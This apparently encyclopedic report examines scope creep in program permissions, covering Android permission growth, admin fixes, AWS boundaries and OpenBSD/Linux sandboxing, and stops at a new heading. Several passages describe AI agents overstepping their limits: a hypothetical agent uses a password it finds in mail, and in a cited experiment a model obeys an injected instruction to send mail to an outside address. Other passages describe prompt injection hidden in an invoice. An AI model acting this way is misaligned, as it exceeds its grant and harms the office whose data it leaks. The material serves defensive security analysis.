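# Scope creep in deployed AI-generated code, and whether a program's access should be fixed at deployment

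## Programs, permissions and deployment

In computer security, scope creep occurs when a program already in service gains access that nobody approved, or keeps access it no longer needs. One proposed remedy is to fix a program's permissions at deployment, when it goes into service, so that any wider access requires a new decision. The problem is older than AI, but it has become more pressing because AI models now write a lot of new software and because some deployed programs are AI agents, which choose their actions as they run.

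A hypothetical bookkeeping office receives suppliers' invoices for its clients in one mailbox, where a mail rule sorts them into a folder named Invoices. The office wants each invoice to appear as a row in one table of its ledger database, with the supplier, client, amount and due date. An employee describes the job to an AI model, which writes a program of perhaps two hundred lines. The office then runs this program, version A, every night. Version A is ordinary code that runs without the model and treats every invoice the same way.

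### Permission, grant and credential

A permission is a recorded right to perform one operation on one resource. Version A needs one permission to read messages in the Invoices folder and another to add rows to the ledger table. Reading and writing the same resource count as separate permissions, a usage that goes back at least to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

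The usual picture of permissions is the access matrix, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, trace to the computer scientist Butler Lampson. It has a row for every user or program and a column for every resource, and each cell lists the operations allowed. For the office it might look like this:

| | Invoices folder | Rest of the mailbox | Ledger table | Outgoing mail |
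|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | read | none | add rows | none |
| Bookkeeper | read, delete | read, delete | read, add, change | send |

A grant is the decision to put an entry in a cell. The matrix shows the result of past grants at one moment, and Miller and colleagues object that a description of a security mechanism is incomplete without the rules for changing the entries. Saltzer and Schroeder had made the same point by asking whether a user named O'Hara could ever get access to a certain file. To answer that, one has to check his entry, but also whether he may edit the list of people with access to the file, whether he may change who edits that list, and so on up. Likewise, if version A could edit its own row, its two permissions would describe only its initial access.

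A credential is a password, key or token that proves to the mail service or the database who is making a request. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a wall around each resource, with a door and a guard who admits visitors only if something they have matches something he knows. In this analogy, the credential is what the visitor shows the guard, and the permission is the entry on the guard's list.

People in a hurry sometimes share a login instead of changing the access list. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which drafts standards for digital identity, gives the example of Bob, who wants Carol to see a file that Alice controls. Alice should change the access list, but if she is away, Bob will more likely give Carol his own login. Carol can then do everything Bob's login allows, even though no list has an entry for her. The bookkeeping office could do the same by pasting the bookkeeper's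 password into version A. The program's row in the matrix would still show the same few permissions, but the program could read all the mail, send messages and alter old ledger entries.

### Authority

Even an accurate matrix leaves something out, because programs act for one another. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives the standard example, a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The staff wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file in its home directory, so they gave it permission to write files there. Customers who used the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer typed the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler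 did, so the operating system opened the file and the debugging text overwrote the billing records.

Every check worked as designed. The customer lacked the permission and had the authority, where authority means everything that someone or something can bring about, directly or through other programs that act on its requests. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, draw the line in this way: permission depends only on the current arrangement of access rights, whereas authority depends also on how every program along the path behaves. That makes authority much harder to work out. An analyst can assume the worst of all the programs in between and get a bound, but the bound yields either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later proposed formal definitions, with separate bounds for current and eventual access.)

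Suppose the office also has a payment service that reads the ledger table each morning and pays whatever is due. If version A writes a wrong row to that table, the service can make a wrong payment, even though version A has no permission to move money.

### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper concern what access a new program should get. One is least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways powerful programs can interfere with one another, and it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

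The principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is that a program starts with no access and receives only what someone has listed. This makes omissions easier to notice. If the office forgets to list the ledger table, version A fails on its first night and somebody notices in the morning. If the office instead lets the program reach everything except a list of forbidden places, and forgets to put the payroll folder on that list, the invoices go through as usual. That mistake can go unnoticed for years, since normal use never touches the folder.

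Miller and Shapiro say that "least" in the 1975 principle could apply to permission or to authority, and that the two are very different. They use two Unix commands that both copy a file to show how much the access a program needs depends on how it receives its instructions. The first, cp, takes two file names as text, so it must be able to open any file the user might name, and so needs all of the user's access. With the second, cat, the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to the program already open, so cat needs no other access. The minimum access for a job therefore depends partly on the system around the program, and an engineer can sometimes lower it by redesigning how requests reach the program.

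### What happens at deployment

A program is deployed when somebody puts a particular version of it into service with particular permissions. At the bookkeeping office, an employee copies version A to a server, creates accounts for it at the mail service and the database, gives those accounts the two permissions, stores the credentials where the program can read them, and schedules the nightly run. Until then, the program had worked on sample invoices, where a mistake did no harm.

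The definition names both the version and the permissions because a judgement that a program is safe applies to the two together. Hardy says that the part of the compiler that wrote debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when the staff gave the compiler permission to write in the home directory. To find that out in advance, he says, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

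Different people decide on a program's permissions in different settings. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the process on Android phones, where the makers of the operating system define a menu of permissions, the app's developer picks from it, and the user sees the choice at installation. In a company's cloud account, an administrator usually decides by attaching a policy to the identity under which the program runs. The operator of an app store can refuse to list an app that requests more permissions than its purpose explains. Whoever sets up an AI agent chooses which tools to connect to it.

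The limit may be enforced in yet another place. An operating system can check each attempt to open a file or a network connection, but the check helps little if it depends only on who started the program. Miller and Shapiro complained in 2003 that Solitaire on any common desktop system ran with all of its user's authority and could have searched the user's e-mail without breaking any rules. Cloud services check each incoming request against the policy for the account that sent it. An app store acts only before installation, so the phone's operating system has to enforce the limit afterwards. An agent framework, the software between an AI model and its tools, makes the check when the model requests a tool.

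Version A's limits depend on checks by the mail service and the database, which hold the folder and the table. If the mail service can grant access only to whole mailboxes, it cannot enforce the matrix entry "Invoices folder: read". Saltzer and Schroeder also call for complete mediation, a check on every access, and they distrust systems that save time by reusing earlier results. If an administrator withdraws version A's access at noon but the mail service keeps using an approval from that morning, the program still has access.

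### Less reading per line

Someone has to judge at deployment what access the program needs. If a colleague wrote the code, that person can ask the colleague. With version A, the employee who grants the permissions may not have read any of the two hundred lines, and the model that wrote them is no longer involved.

AI-generated code is now common. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 22 April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The figure is self-reported and covers only one company, and the industry-wide share remains unmeasured. Google also says that its engineers approve the code, so people may still review what AI writes.

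The volume of changes, however, makes it harder to believe that people read them closely. GitHub, the largest site where programmers store and share code, had more than 180 million users and accepted 43 million proposed changes a month in October 2025, by its own figures in heise online's *GitHub* (2025). A year later the Japanese trade site @IT, in *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), reported over 225 million developers and 1.3 billion accepted changes in twelve months, or about 108 million a month. That is two and a half times as many changes from a quarter more people. GitHub's totals do not show who read the changes, and AI now does some of the reviewing. But for human reading to have kept up, each person would have to read about twice as many changes as the year before, which seems unlikely.

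### The same job done by an agent

Version B of the invoice program replaces the two hundred lines with an agent, a system in which an AI model chooses actions at run time and carries them out through tools. The office gives the model a standing instruction to enter new invoices in the ledger, along with tools for listing messages, opening a message and adding a row. Each night the model picks a tool call, the framework runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model has dealt with the folder. On most nights the ledger ends up the same as it would under version A. If a supplier sends a photograph of a paper invoice, version B may still be able to enter it, whereas version A stops with an error.

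The two versions can hold identical permissions, but they differ in what an inspection can reveal. An engineer can read version A in an afternoon and list the operations it could attempt. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, since it in effect composes a new one for each task, and that the same instruction can produce different behaviour on different runs. They therefore doubt that a model can serve as its own guard. Even if a check is right 99 times in 100, an attacker can search for the cases it gets wrong. It is also not always clear where to put an outside check. Some agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and it is hard to write a rule about clicks that distinguishes an invoice from a payslip.

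Agents, unlike version A, are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that an agent reads and the agent follows them. A supplier's invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last fifty messages to an outside address. Version A would at worst copy the instruction into the ledger, but the model in version B would receive it alongside the office's own instruction and might act on it. The supplier, who has no permissions in the mailbox, would then gain authority over it through the agent, much as Tymshare's customer did through the compiler. Having agents ignore all instructions in what they read would not solve the problem because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, agents legitimately take direction from such material. A tool's documentation is one example.

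Whether any messages leave the office then depends on whether the office set up version B so that it can send mail. If version B has its own account with only the two permissions, it cannot. But offices often let an agent work under an employee's login. In *We have to be careful about our terms*, a message to a mailing list, Karp (2025) complained about people who talk about least privilege for AI agents but mean only the level at which users log in. By that definition, version B would satisfy least privilege even with all of the bookkeeper's permissions.

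Some months later the office wants to send payment reminders to clients whose invoices are nearly due. This requires permission to read ledger rows as well as add them, look up clients' addresses and send mail, none of which the old job needed. With version A, somebody has to obtain new code, deploy it and grant the extra permissions before any reminder goes out. Version B needs only one more sentence in its standing instruction. If the agent has its own account with narrow permissions, it will fail at the first reminder and the office will have to decide whether to grant more. If it runs under the bookkeeper's login, the reminders will go out that night, because the agent has been able to send mail since its first day, although nobody ever considered giving it that permission.

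## What counts as scope creep, and how it happens

Scope creep occurs when a program's access grows without approval or when the program keeps access it no longer needs. Version B's payment reminders under the bookkeeper's login fit neither form, because only the agent's job changed.

An agent's access can grow without scope creep if someone decides to widen it. For example, the office might consider the reminders, decide that they are worth the risk, and give a narrowly limited version B permission to read ledger rows and send mail. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate issued in May 2026 with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends starting agents with little access and widening it in phases.

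Scope creep can only be recognised by comparing a program's access with an approved level. If nobody at the office wrote down what version A was for and what access it needed, nobody can tell two years later whether its access has crept. Some approvals are also weaker than others. A phone user who taps "allow" to dismiss a dialog has approved the request, but with much less scrutiny than an engineer who checked it against the program's job.

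Retention can happen without any change to the permissions. Suppose the suppliers move to a web portal and stop e-mailing invoices, but the office leaves version A's mail permission in place. The program's row in the access matrix is the same as on its first day, but the program no longer needs one of the permissions listed there. Researchers tend to study either growth or retention and call either one "creep", so their figures often measure different things.

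### Over-granting, escalation and taking

Over-granting happens at the start. If the office gives version A access to the whole mailbox because that is quicker than limiting it to one folder, the program has too much access from its first night, even if it never gains more.

Over-granting can also hide creep. Before 2015, Android users had to approve an app's permissions at installation and approve any additions later. *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2020) reports that many developers therefore requested extra permissions in the first release, so that later releases could use them without asking users again. Such an app's permission list would grow little over the years because the extra permissions were already on it, so a stable list is weak evidence of least privilege.

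The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance uses "scope creep" for what this report calls over-granting. It describes organisations that grant permissions too broadly during design, and its examples are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking, and an e-mail assistant that can write to any inbox. Neither example requires access to grow after deployment, so the guidance is not evidence about such growth. A rule against widening access later would not remove either bot's excess access.

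Privilege escalation means exploiting a flaw to gain access that nobody granted. If a bug in the database let version A change old ledger entries when it has permission only to add rows, that would be escalation. The usual remedy is to fix the bug. Scope creep can happen without a bug, because the mail service and the database can correctly enforce permission lists that have become wrong.

An agent can also take access that happens to be within reach. Version B might open a message in which the bookkeeper once sent a colleague her password, and use that password to finish a task. This could happen without an administrator widening the agent's permissions or any software malfunctioning. Version A would not do this however many times it read the message, because nothing in its two hundred lines of code uses passwords it finds in the mail.

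### Updates that ask for more

The best data on how programs' access grows comes from phone apps. Every Android app includes a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it may request, so researchers can compare one version with the next without the developer's help.

Taylor and Martinovic (2016), in *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store*, recorded the listed permissions of every app they could find in Google's app store. They took a snapshot every three months from March 2015 to June 2016 and added other researchers' snapshot from October 2014. They counted only the permissions Android calls dangerous, which guard private data such as contacts, location and text messages.

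In a typical quarter, 86 percent of apps had no update. Of those that did, 78.9 percent kept the same number of dangerous permissions, 13.2 percent added at least one, and 7.9 percent removed at least one. About 25,000 apps a quarter added dangerous permissions, a little under 2 percent of the whole store, and most often they added only one.

The number of permissions per app grew slowly. Over the twenty months, apps with more than a million downloads went from an average of 5.1 dangerous permissions to 5.5, and apps with between a thousand and a million went from 2.44 to 2.54. Popular apps were the most likely to add permissions. In a random sample of 20,000 apps, 18 percent of those with over a million downloads added them, compared with 5 percent of the rest. Taylor and Martinovic did not adjust for how often developers updated an app, which may explain part of that gap. Free apps also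 added permissions more often than paid ones (4.8 percent compared with 2.1 percent), perhaps because many of them include advertising code.

Some of the additions look like mistakes. Taylor and Martinovic searched for permissions that an app lacked, then had, then lacked again, and found 7,574 cases for the calendar-editing permission alone. They think it more likely that developers misunderstood what their apps needed and later corrected themselves than that they were adding and dropping calendar features so often. The snapshots were three months apart, so the search would have missed any permission added and removed between two of them.

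An app may also have to request more access to keep doing the same job. *Runtime Permission Issues in Android Apps* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a developer whose app could scan for Bluetooth devices on every phone except those running Android 10. From that version on, Google required apps that scan for Bluetooth to hold a background location permission as well. The developer had to ask users for their location or lose the feature. Between Android 6 and Android 7 alone, 22 such links between a function and its required permission changed, and Wang and colleagues found 6,284 apps on GitHub that used those functions.

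The Play Store figures therefore measure how often apps request more access, which is only an upper limit on how often their access grows without approval. Developers had good reasons for some of the requests, and users could refuse some of them. But it is doubtful how much protection the chance to refuse gives. Taylor and Martinovic cite an experiment in which 40.4 percent of users continued to accept intrusive and unnecessary requests that appeared while the app was running. Android also grants many additional permissions without asking the user.

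### Grants that nobody sees

Android sorts dangerous permissions into groups, such as the SMS group, which includes permissions to read, receive and send text messages. Once a user has granted an app one permission in a group, the system automatically grants any other permission in that group when a later version requests it. Google's Play Store worked in a similar way in 2014. The Hacker News (2014) quoted the company as saying that people with automatic updates would not need to review new permissions within a group they had already accepted.

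Google's reason is that people who see too many dialogs stop reading them. But a group can combine permissions with very different risks. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) gives the example of a security app that reads text messages to pick up login codes. If an update adds permission to send messages, the phone grants it without asking the user, and whoever controls the app can then send messages to premium-rate numbers at the user's expense.

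To test the mechanism, Calciati and colleagues altered an open-source birthday reminder app that already had permission to read contacts. Their version also requested access to the list of accounts on the phone, such as Google and Facebook accounts. At the time, both permissions belonged to the same group, so the update went through without prompting the user, and the app could then send the list to the researchers' server.

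They also compared successive versions of real apps. About 17 percent of apps in a collection from ApkPure, an independent app store, had at some point requested a permission that Android would grant automatically. The share was about 7 percent in AndroZoo, a much larger archive maintained by researchers. Many of these requests seem to have given the apps no new access. In AndroZoo, 39,737 apps requested permission to read the phone's storage when they already had permission to write to it, which includes reading. In total, 55,442 AndroZoo apps had an automatic grant. If that total includes the storage requests, as it appears to, most of the affected apps may have gained nothing from them.

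Calciati and colleagues analysed the apps' code and confirmed that apps used at least 56 percent of the automatically granted permissions, and not all of these uses were harmless. A quiz game meant to teach children good manners requested the list of accounts in a version from 9 August 2016. A version published two days later requested the contacts, which Android granted automatically. The game sent the phone's entire contact list to a remote server when it started. A keyboard app with over 100 million installations gained access to the call history in the same way and contained code that sent it to the company's servers, although a user was unlikely to trigger it.

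The newer study by Akanji and colleagues is larger and reaches a similar figure. Of 2.24 million apps with at least two versions in AndroZoo, 17.0 percent had added a permission within a group they already used, averaging 2.44 additions each. The researchers also built pairs of small test apps and installed them on phones running Android 16. In all nine groups of dangerous permissions, Android granted the added permission without a dialog or notification.

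The 17 percent covers versions from 2013 to 2025, and much of the expansion happened early in that period. The number of apps that expanded in this way peaked at around 22,000 in 2016 and was between about 500 and 2,700 a year from 2022 to 2024. Because these are counts, part of the fall may reflect how many recent versions the archive holds. For 22.8 percent of the expanding apps, the two versions came from different stores and might be regional variants that no single user received one after the other. Storage is one of three groups that together account for 94.5 percent of the expansions, and some storage expansions may be as empty as those in the earlier study.

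Akanji and colleagues provide better evidence that the mechanism still matters. They ran a monitoring app for 96 days on a single phone with 214 apps, and it recorded 23 silent expansions in 13 apps, some of which had over a billion installations. One phone is weak evidence about phones in general, but the result shows that the expansions are not confined to neglected apps or old versions of Android.

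Criminals are not responsible for most of these expansions. Over 98 percent of the expanding apps had not been flagged as malicious by at least twenty antivirus products. Apps that had been flagged were somewhat more likely to have expanded, but most of that difference disappears after adjusting for the number of permissions an app requests. A developer who adds a feature and receives the permission automatically may not know that the user saw no notice.

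Google has responded by reorganizing some permission groups. In 2018 it moved call history into its own group and restricted which apps in its store could use it. By 2020, expansions involving text messages and call history had fallen 80 percent from their 2017 level. In 2022 Google split access to media files into separate permissions for images, video and audio. Expansions in the storage group fell that year, then rose to 8,159 in 2023, well above the 2,985 recorded before the split. Google had left the old, broader storage permission in the same group, so an app with access only to photos could silently acquire it.

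Users cannot easily undo such a grant. When an app that can already see photos adds permission to see videos, the phone's settings show a single switch for both, so refusing the videos means losing the photos too. Many users also would not know to look. When researchers tested Android users, only 6.1 percent could accurately work out from the information on the screen what a permission group covered.

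### Clearing an error message

In a company, access often grows because something has stopped working. Suppose an upgrade of the office's database leaves version A unable to add rows, and the log shows only "access denied". The right repair is to find and restore the one missing permission, but it is quicker to give the program's account every permission on the database, check that the invoices go through, and move on.

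Xu and colleagues found in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) that the administrator's repair introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1 percent of the cases they studied. Many of these misconfigurations came from trial and error by people who had misunderstood the cause of the error. In one example involving a file server, a single setting blocked certain files. The error message didn't identify the setting, and the administrators tried several changes blindly, some of which opened security holes.

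The cases concern people who had lost access to data they were supposed to have, but a program's account fails in the same way and the same administrators repair it. People don't complain in the same way when an account has too much access, and Saltzer and Schroeder used this asymmetry to argue for starting with no access. An administrator who has made four changes before the error goes away also has little reason to find out which one worked and reverse the others. The administrator may reasonably describe each incident as a repair, but each can leave a little extra access behind.

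This kind of growth is harder to classify than an automatic grant on a phone, because a person with the authority to grant the access approved it. It still counts as scope creep if that person approved it to get the invoices running again and nobody considered whether version A should be able to delete the ledger. If a program can edit its own permission settings, its access can grow without even this approval. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to prohibit agents from editing their own permission settings.

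### New connections

A program's access can also grow because of a decision about another program, even while its own code and permissions stay the same. Suppose the bookkeeping office introduced its payment service only in the second year. From then on, version A's mistakes in the ledger could cause wrong payments. The change would appear in the access matrix as a new row for the payment service, and nothing in version A's row would prompt anyone to examine version A again.

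Similarly, an Android phone app can offer its data to other apps and define its own permission to guard it. Unless the developer makes the permission stricter, Android grants it to any app that requests it, without asking the user or listing it in the settings. An app that holds the user's contacts can therefore share them with an app that the user never allowed to see them, as soon as both are installed.

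Akanji and colleagues found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which one app's code requested the other's data in this way. For 39 of the pairs, they built a small test app with no dangerous permissions and ran it on a phone, and it obtained the data every time. In twelve pairs the data was mainly contact details, in eight it was login credentials, and in one it was medical records. They traced the requesting code in 273 of the 307 pairs, and in 126 of those it was entirely in third-party libraries. Developers who added such a library for advertising or statistics may not have known that it would read another app's data.

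Giving an agent a new connection may be as simple as adding a tool to a list, and every tool brings its own access. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical agent that sorts customer-support requests and looks up account information. Its owners add a scheduling component from another company without thoroughly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker who takes over that component can reach sensitive account functions through the agent, and then move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. When the owners approved the scheduling tool, they also made the agent's authority available to whoever controls that tool, without considering that they were doing so.

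The guidance makes a similar point about agents that work together. If one agent fully trusts another, anyone who compromises the second can influence the first. Each new partner agent can therefore expand what an outsider can do, even if the company grants no new permissions.

### Access that outlives its task

The last way scope creep happens is through inaction. A company connects a program to a service for a project, the project ends, and the permission stays. Nobody removes it because doing so takes effort and might break something, and leaving it causes no immediate problems.

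Scope creep is more likely when agents keep memory between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these agents with ones that discard everything at the end of each task. An agent with memory may store credentials and records of past permissions along with its notes, and a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. The paper lists "scope non-expansion" among the properties that such an agent should preserve. An agent that discards everything has this property automatically because it carries nothing over. In the 435 works surveyed, researchers paid more attention to how agents accumulate and retrieve information than to how they discard it.

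Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a way to measure the leftover access. At each step of a job, they count the permissions that the agent could use but does not need at that step, and add up the counts:

$$\text{total excess}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}|A_t\setminus P_t|$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $A_t$ is the set of permissions the agent could use at step $t$, and $P_t$ is the set it needs at that step. Part of the excess is stale, meaning the agent needed those permissions earlier and will not need them again. Yu and colleagues use the term "privilege creep" only for this stale part.

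They illustrate the measure with a three-step job in which an agent reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message. Each step needs one permission. Under the first policy, the agent gets all three permissions at the start and keeps them. Under the second, it gets each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it. Under the third, each permission is a lease that expires at the end of its step. The table lists the excess permissions at each step.

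| Step | All fixed at the start | Added when needed and kept | One-step leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | configure, message (both early) | none | none |
| Configure | read (stale), message (early) | read (stale) | none |
| Message | read, configure (both stale) | read, configure (both stale) | none |
| Total excess | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Stale part | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Adding permissions as the agent needs them, rather than granting them all at the start, halves the total, but it removes only the early excess. A permission becomes stale after its last use, and neither policy revokes it then, so the stale part is the same under both. Similarly, a program with permissions fixed at deployment cannot gain new ones, but it can keep permissions for work it has finished.

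The excess rises quickly with the length of the job. If each step needs one new permission, a job of $T$ steps has a total excess of $T(T-1)$ when all permissions are fixed at the start, and half that when permissions are added as needed and kept. For ten steps, the totals are 90 and 45, and the stale part is 45 in both cases.

Yu and colleagues then applied the policies to twelve longer jobs involving file storage, communication and cloud services. The average total excess was 26 with permissions fixed at the start, 13 with permissions added and kept, and 0 with one-step leases. The stale part of that excess was 13, 13 and 0, respectively. Giving the agent every permission in the relevant field, needed or not, raised the total excess to 117.33 but left the stale part at 13, because a permission the agent never needed cannot become stale.

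These averages are less informative than they seem, because they follow from how Yu and colleagues wrote the jobs. Each job has four to seven steps, with one permission per step and no permission needed twice. The formula above gives averages of 26 and 13 for equal numbers of jobs with four, five, six and seven steps, so anyone could have calculated them without running anything. Yu and colleagues accept this, and present the exercise as a check that their measures work as intended. Real jobs have retries and branches, and return to earlier steps. The lease policy also took the permission needed at each step from the correct answers the researchers had written down. A working system would have to guess, and a wrong guess would either leave excess access or stop the job.

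A separate experiment used an actual model, Qwen2 7B, which is small and old by 2026 standards. Its task was to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original, all in a simulated mailbox. In half of the 24 runs, after the approved reply had gone out, a fake delivery receipt arrived with an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to obey in all twelve. The second message went out in all nine runs under the three policies that left the permission to send in place. In the three runs under the lease policy, the attempt failed because the permission had expired, and the model went on to archive the original message. It completed its assigned task in all 24 runs.

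That example shows why stale access matters, because the agent had been allowed to send mail one step earlier. It provides little evidence about agents in general, since Yu and colleagues used one model, one task and one injected instruction, and the three repetitions of each condition came out the same. The lease also limited only which operation the model could perform, not who could receive the mail. If the instruction had arrived before the approved reply, while sending was still allowed, the lease would presumably have let the message through.

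### The Salesloft Drift theft

A 2025 data theft shows how hard it can be to apply these distinctions. Companies used Drift, an AI chat tool owned by the sales software maker Salesloft, to talk to potential customers on their websites. Many had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer records, so that Drift could look people up and save conversations. In August, attackers who had stolen Drift's credentials used these connections to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. They searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the credentials on 20 August, twelve days after the earliest known theft.

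Growth in Drift's access does not seem to have caused the breach. The attackers used access that Drift's customers had given it, and the public accounts do not describe that access widening after installation. The attackers also did not have to trick the AI model, because the stolen credentials let them connect to Salesforce directly. Freezing Drift's permissions at installation would have left those credentials just as useful.

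Over-granting is a better explanation, though it explains the damage more than the theft itself. The theft required stolen credentials, but what the attackers could copy depended on what each customer had allowed Drift to read. A tool that talks to potential customers needs contact records. It is less clear why it would need old support cases, which were among the records taken and in which people had sometimes pasted passwords. A company that also used Drift to answer support questions might have had a good reason to grant that access, so whether the access was excessive depends on the customer. For any company that had stopped using Drift but left the connection in place, the problem was scope creep, because the access had lasted longer than the task it was granted for.

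## What it can mean to freeze a program's access

A program's access is frozen if nobody can widen it after deployment without a new deployment decision. At least five arrangements fit or nearly fit that description, and they work differently once something changes. For example, a company that had only ruled out additions to Drift's permissions could have cut them back after it stopped using the tool, but not if it had fixed them completely.

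In what follows, $A_0$ is the set of permissions a program has at deployment, and $A_t$ is the set it has at a later time $t$.

### A fixed set

The strictest way to freeze a program's access is to keep its set of permissions the same for as long as it is in service, so that $A_t = A_0$. Nobody could add to version A's two permissions or remove either of them. Only someone with the power to redeploy the program with a different list could widen its access.

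The ban on removals is usually a nuisance. If attackers stole version A's mail credential, the office could not withdraw just the permission to read mail and would have to shut down the whole program. Stale permissions also stay in place, as they did in Yu and colleagues' comparison.

What a program can reach can also change while its list of permissions stays the same. If somebody edits the mail rule so that payslips land in the Invoices folder, version A can read payslips without any new permissions.

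### A ceiling

With a ceiling, the deployer chooses a maximum set $C$, and the program's actual permissions $A_t$ can change as long as $A_t \subseteq C$. Anyone who can grant permissions can still widen the program's access up to the ceiling, and anyone who can edit the ceiling can widen it further.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers ceilings under the name "permissions boundaries". An administrator normally grants access by attaching a policy to an identity, which is either a user or a role that a program can run under. A boundary is a second policy on the same identity, and it lists the most that the first policy can grant. If $G_t$ is what the first policy grants, the identity can do only what both policies allow:

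$$A_t = G_t \cap C$$

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user called Shirley, whose boundary covers storage, monitoring and virtual servers. Her only grant is for creating new users, which the boundary doesn't cover. She therefore can't do anything, because a boundary doesn't grant access by itself.

Suppose the office kept its ledger in AWS and gave version A a boundary that covers adding and reading rows in the ledger table, but at first granted it permission only to add them. When the payment reminders came up, an administrator could let version A read rows without changing the boundary, but could not let it send mail. Whether this counts as frozen access depends on what people decided on the first day. If they considered and accepted both operations, the later grant only makes use of that decision. If they drew the boundary wide to save trouble, version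 A's access can grow a lot without anyone having judged the added access. Shirley's boundary is very wide because it allows every operation in three services, which would include any that AWS adds later.

Boundaries also have gaps. In AWS, an administrator can attach a policy to a resource, such as a stored password, and name the users who may access it. Within one account, this policy works even if a user's boundary does not cover the resource. In AWS's example, an employee can read a stored secret for this reason, but he can't open the company's logs because his boundary explicitly denies access to them. A boundary does limit a resource policy that names a role, but not one that names a single session of that role. An administrator who wants a dependable limit therefore has to list what is forbidden as well as what is allowed.

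### Reduce-only access

A program with reduce-only access can give up permissions while it runs but can never regain them. Formally, $A_t \subseteq A_s$ whenever $t$ is later than $s$. Several operating systems support this, and the program usually reduces its own access. A program written to do harm would keep its permissions, so the main purpose is to limit the damage when an outsider exploits a bug in a program written in good faith.

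OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first, has two system calls (requests from a program to the kernel, the core of the operating system) for limiting a program's access. The first, described in *unveil*, limits which files a program can see. The second, described in *PLEDGE(2)*, limits which kinds of operation it can perform. For this second call, the program lists which of about three dozen groups of kernel functions it will need. OpenBSD calls these groups promises.

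If version A ran on an OpenBSD server, a careful author could arrange each night's run like this:

1. The program calls unveil with the folder that holds its credentials, for reading only. The rest of the file system disappears from its view.
2. It calls unveil again to add its log folder, for writing and creating files, and once more with no folder at all, which locks the list. Before the lock, each call can open up more of the file system, so unveil is reduce-only from this point on. OpenBSD strongly recommends locking it.
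3. It calls pledge with six promises: stdio (basic computing, and the use of files and connections that are already open), rpath, wpath and cpath (reading, writing and creating files), inet (network connections) and dns (looking up network addresses).
4. It reads its credentials, opens its log, and connects to the mail service and the database.
5. It calls pledge again with stdio alone. The log and the two connections still work because they are already open, but the program can't open anything else.
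6. It downloads the invoices and enters them in the ledger.

Suppose a malicious invoice takes control of version A at the last step. The attacker's code can't read other files on the server or contact the attacker's computer. The kernel kills a program for most forbidden operations, and a call to pledge that tries to get inet back fails. But the attacker's code can still use the two open connections. It can send the database any command that version A's account there allows, and OpenBSD can't distinguish the Invoices folder from a payroll folder on somebody else's mail server. If a database administrator gave the account permission one afternoon to delete rows, version A could delete rows that night with the same calls to pledge. The office would have to freeze the permissions at the two services separately.

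Unveil also treats replaced folders differently from replaced files. It identifies a folder as the particular one that existed at the time of the call, so if someone deletes it and creates another with the same name, the program can't see the new one. It identifies a file by its name, so the program can still see a replacement.

FreeBSD, a related operating system, has a stricter mechanism called Capsicum. According to *CAPSICUM(4)*, a program that enters "capability mode" loses all access to the general file system and can use only what it already has open or what another process hands to it. It can also restrict each open file, for instance by allowing reading and writing but not changes to who may use it. No process can leave capability mode, and any child process starts in it. *CAP_ENTER(2)* warns that a process may also inherit other things, such as the contents of memory, so the programmer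 has to consider what the process holds when it enters.

The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* describes a flag, no_new_privs, that stops a process from gaining access by starting a program that runs with higher privileges than the user who starts it. A process that sets the flag can't unset it, and every program it starts inherits it. But the flag doesn't remove access the process already has, and a sufficiently privileged process can still gain more access by changing its user identity or receiving open files from another process.

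Landlock, also part of Linux, is closer to pledge and unveil. Salaün (2026) describes in *Landlock* how a process writes a set of rules and enforces them on itself. It can later add more sets but never remove one, and it can open a file only if every set allows it. Child processes inherit the rules. The rules don't apply to files that were already open. Network rules specify a port, the number that identifies a type of service, but not a particular computer, so a rule that lets version A connect to the office's mail service would also let it connect to the same port on an attacker's machine.

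Landlock's protection also depends on the age of the kernel. Salaün recommends that programs check which restrictions the kernel supports and enforce only those. On a kernel without Landlock, his sample code prints a message and skips the restrictions. This is sensible for software that has to run on many machines, but version A could gain access if the office moved it, unchanged, to an older server.

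### Access tied to one version of the code

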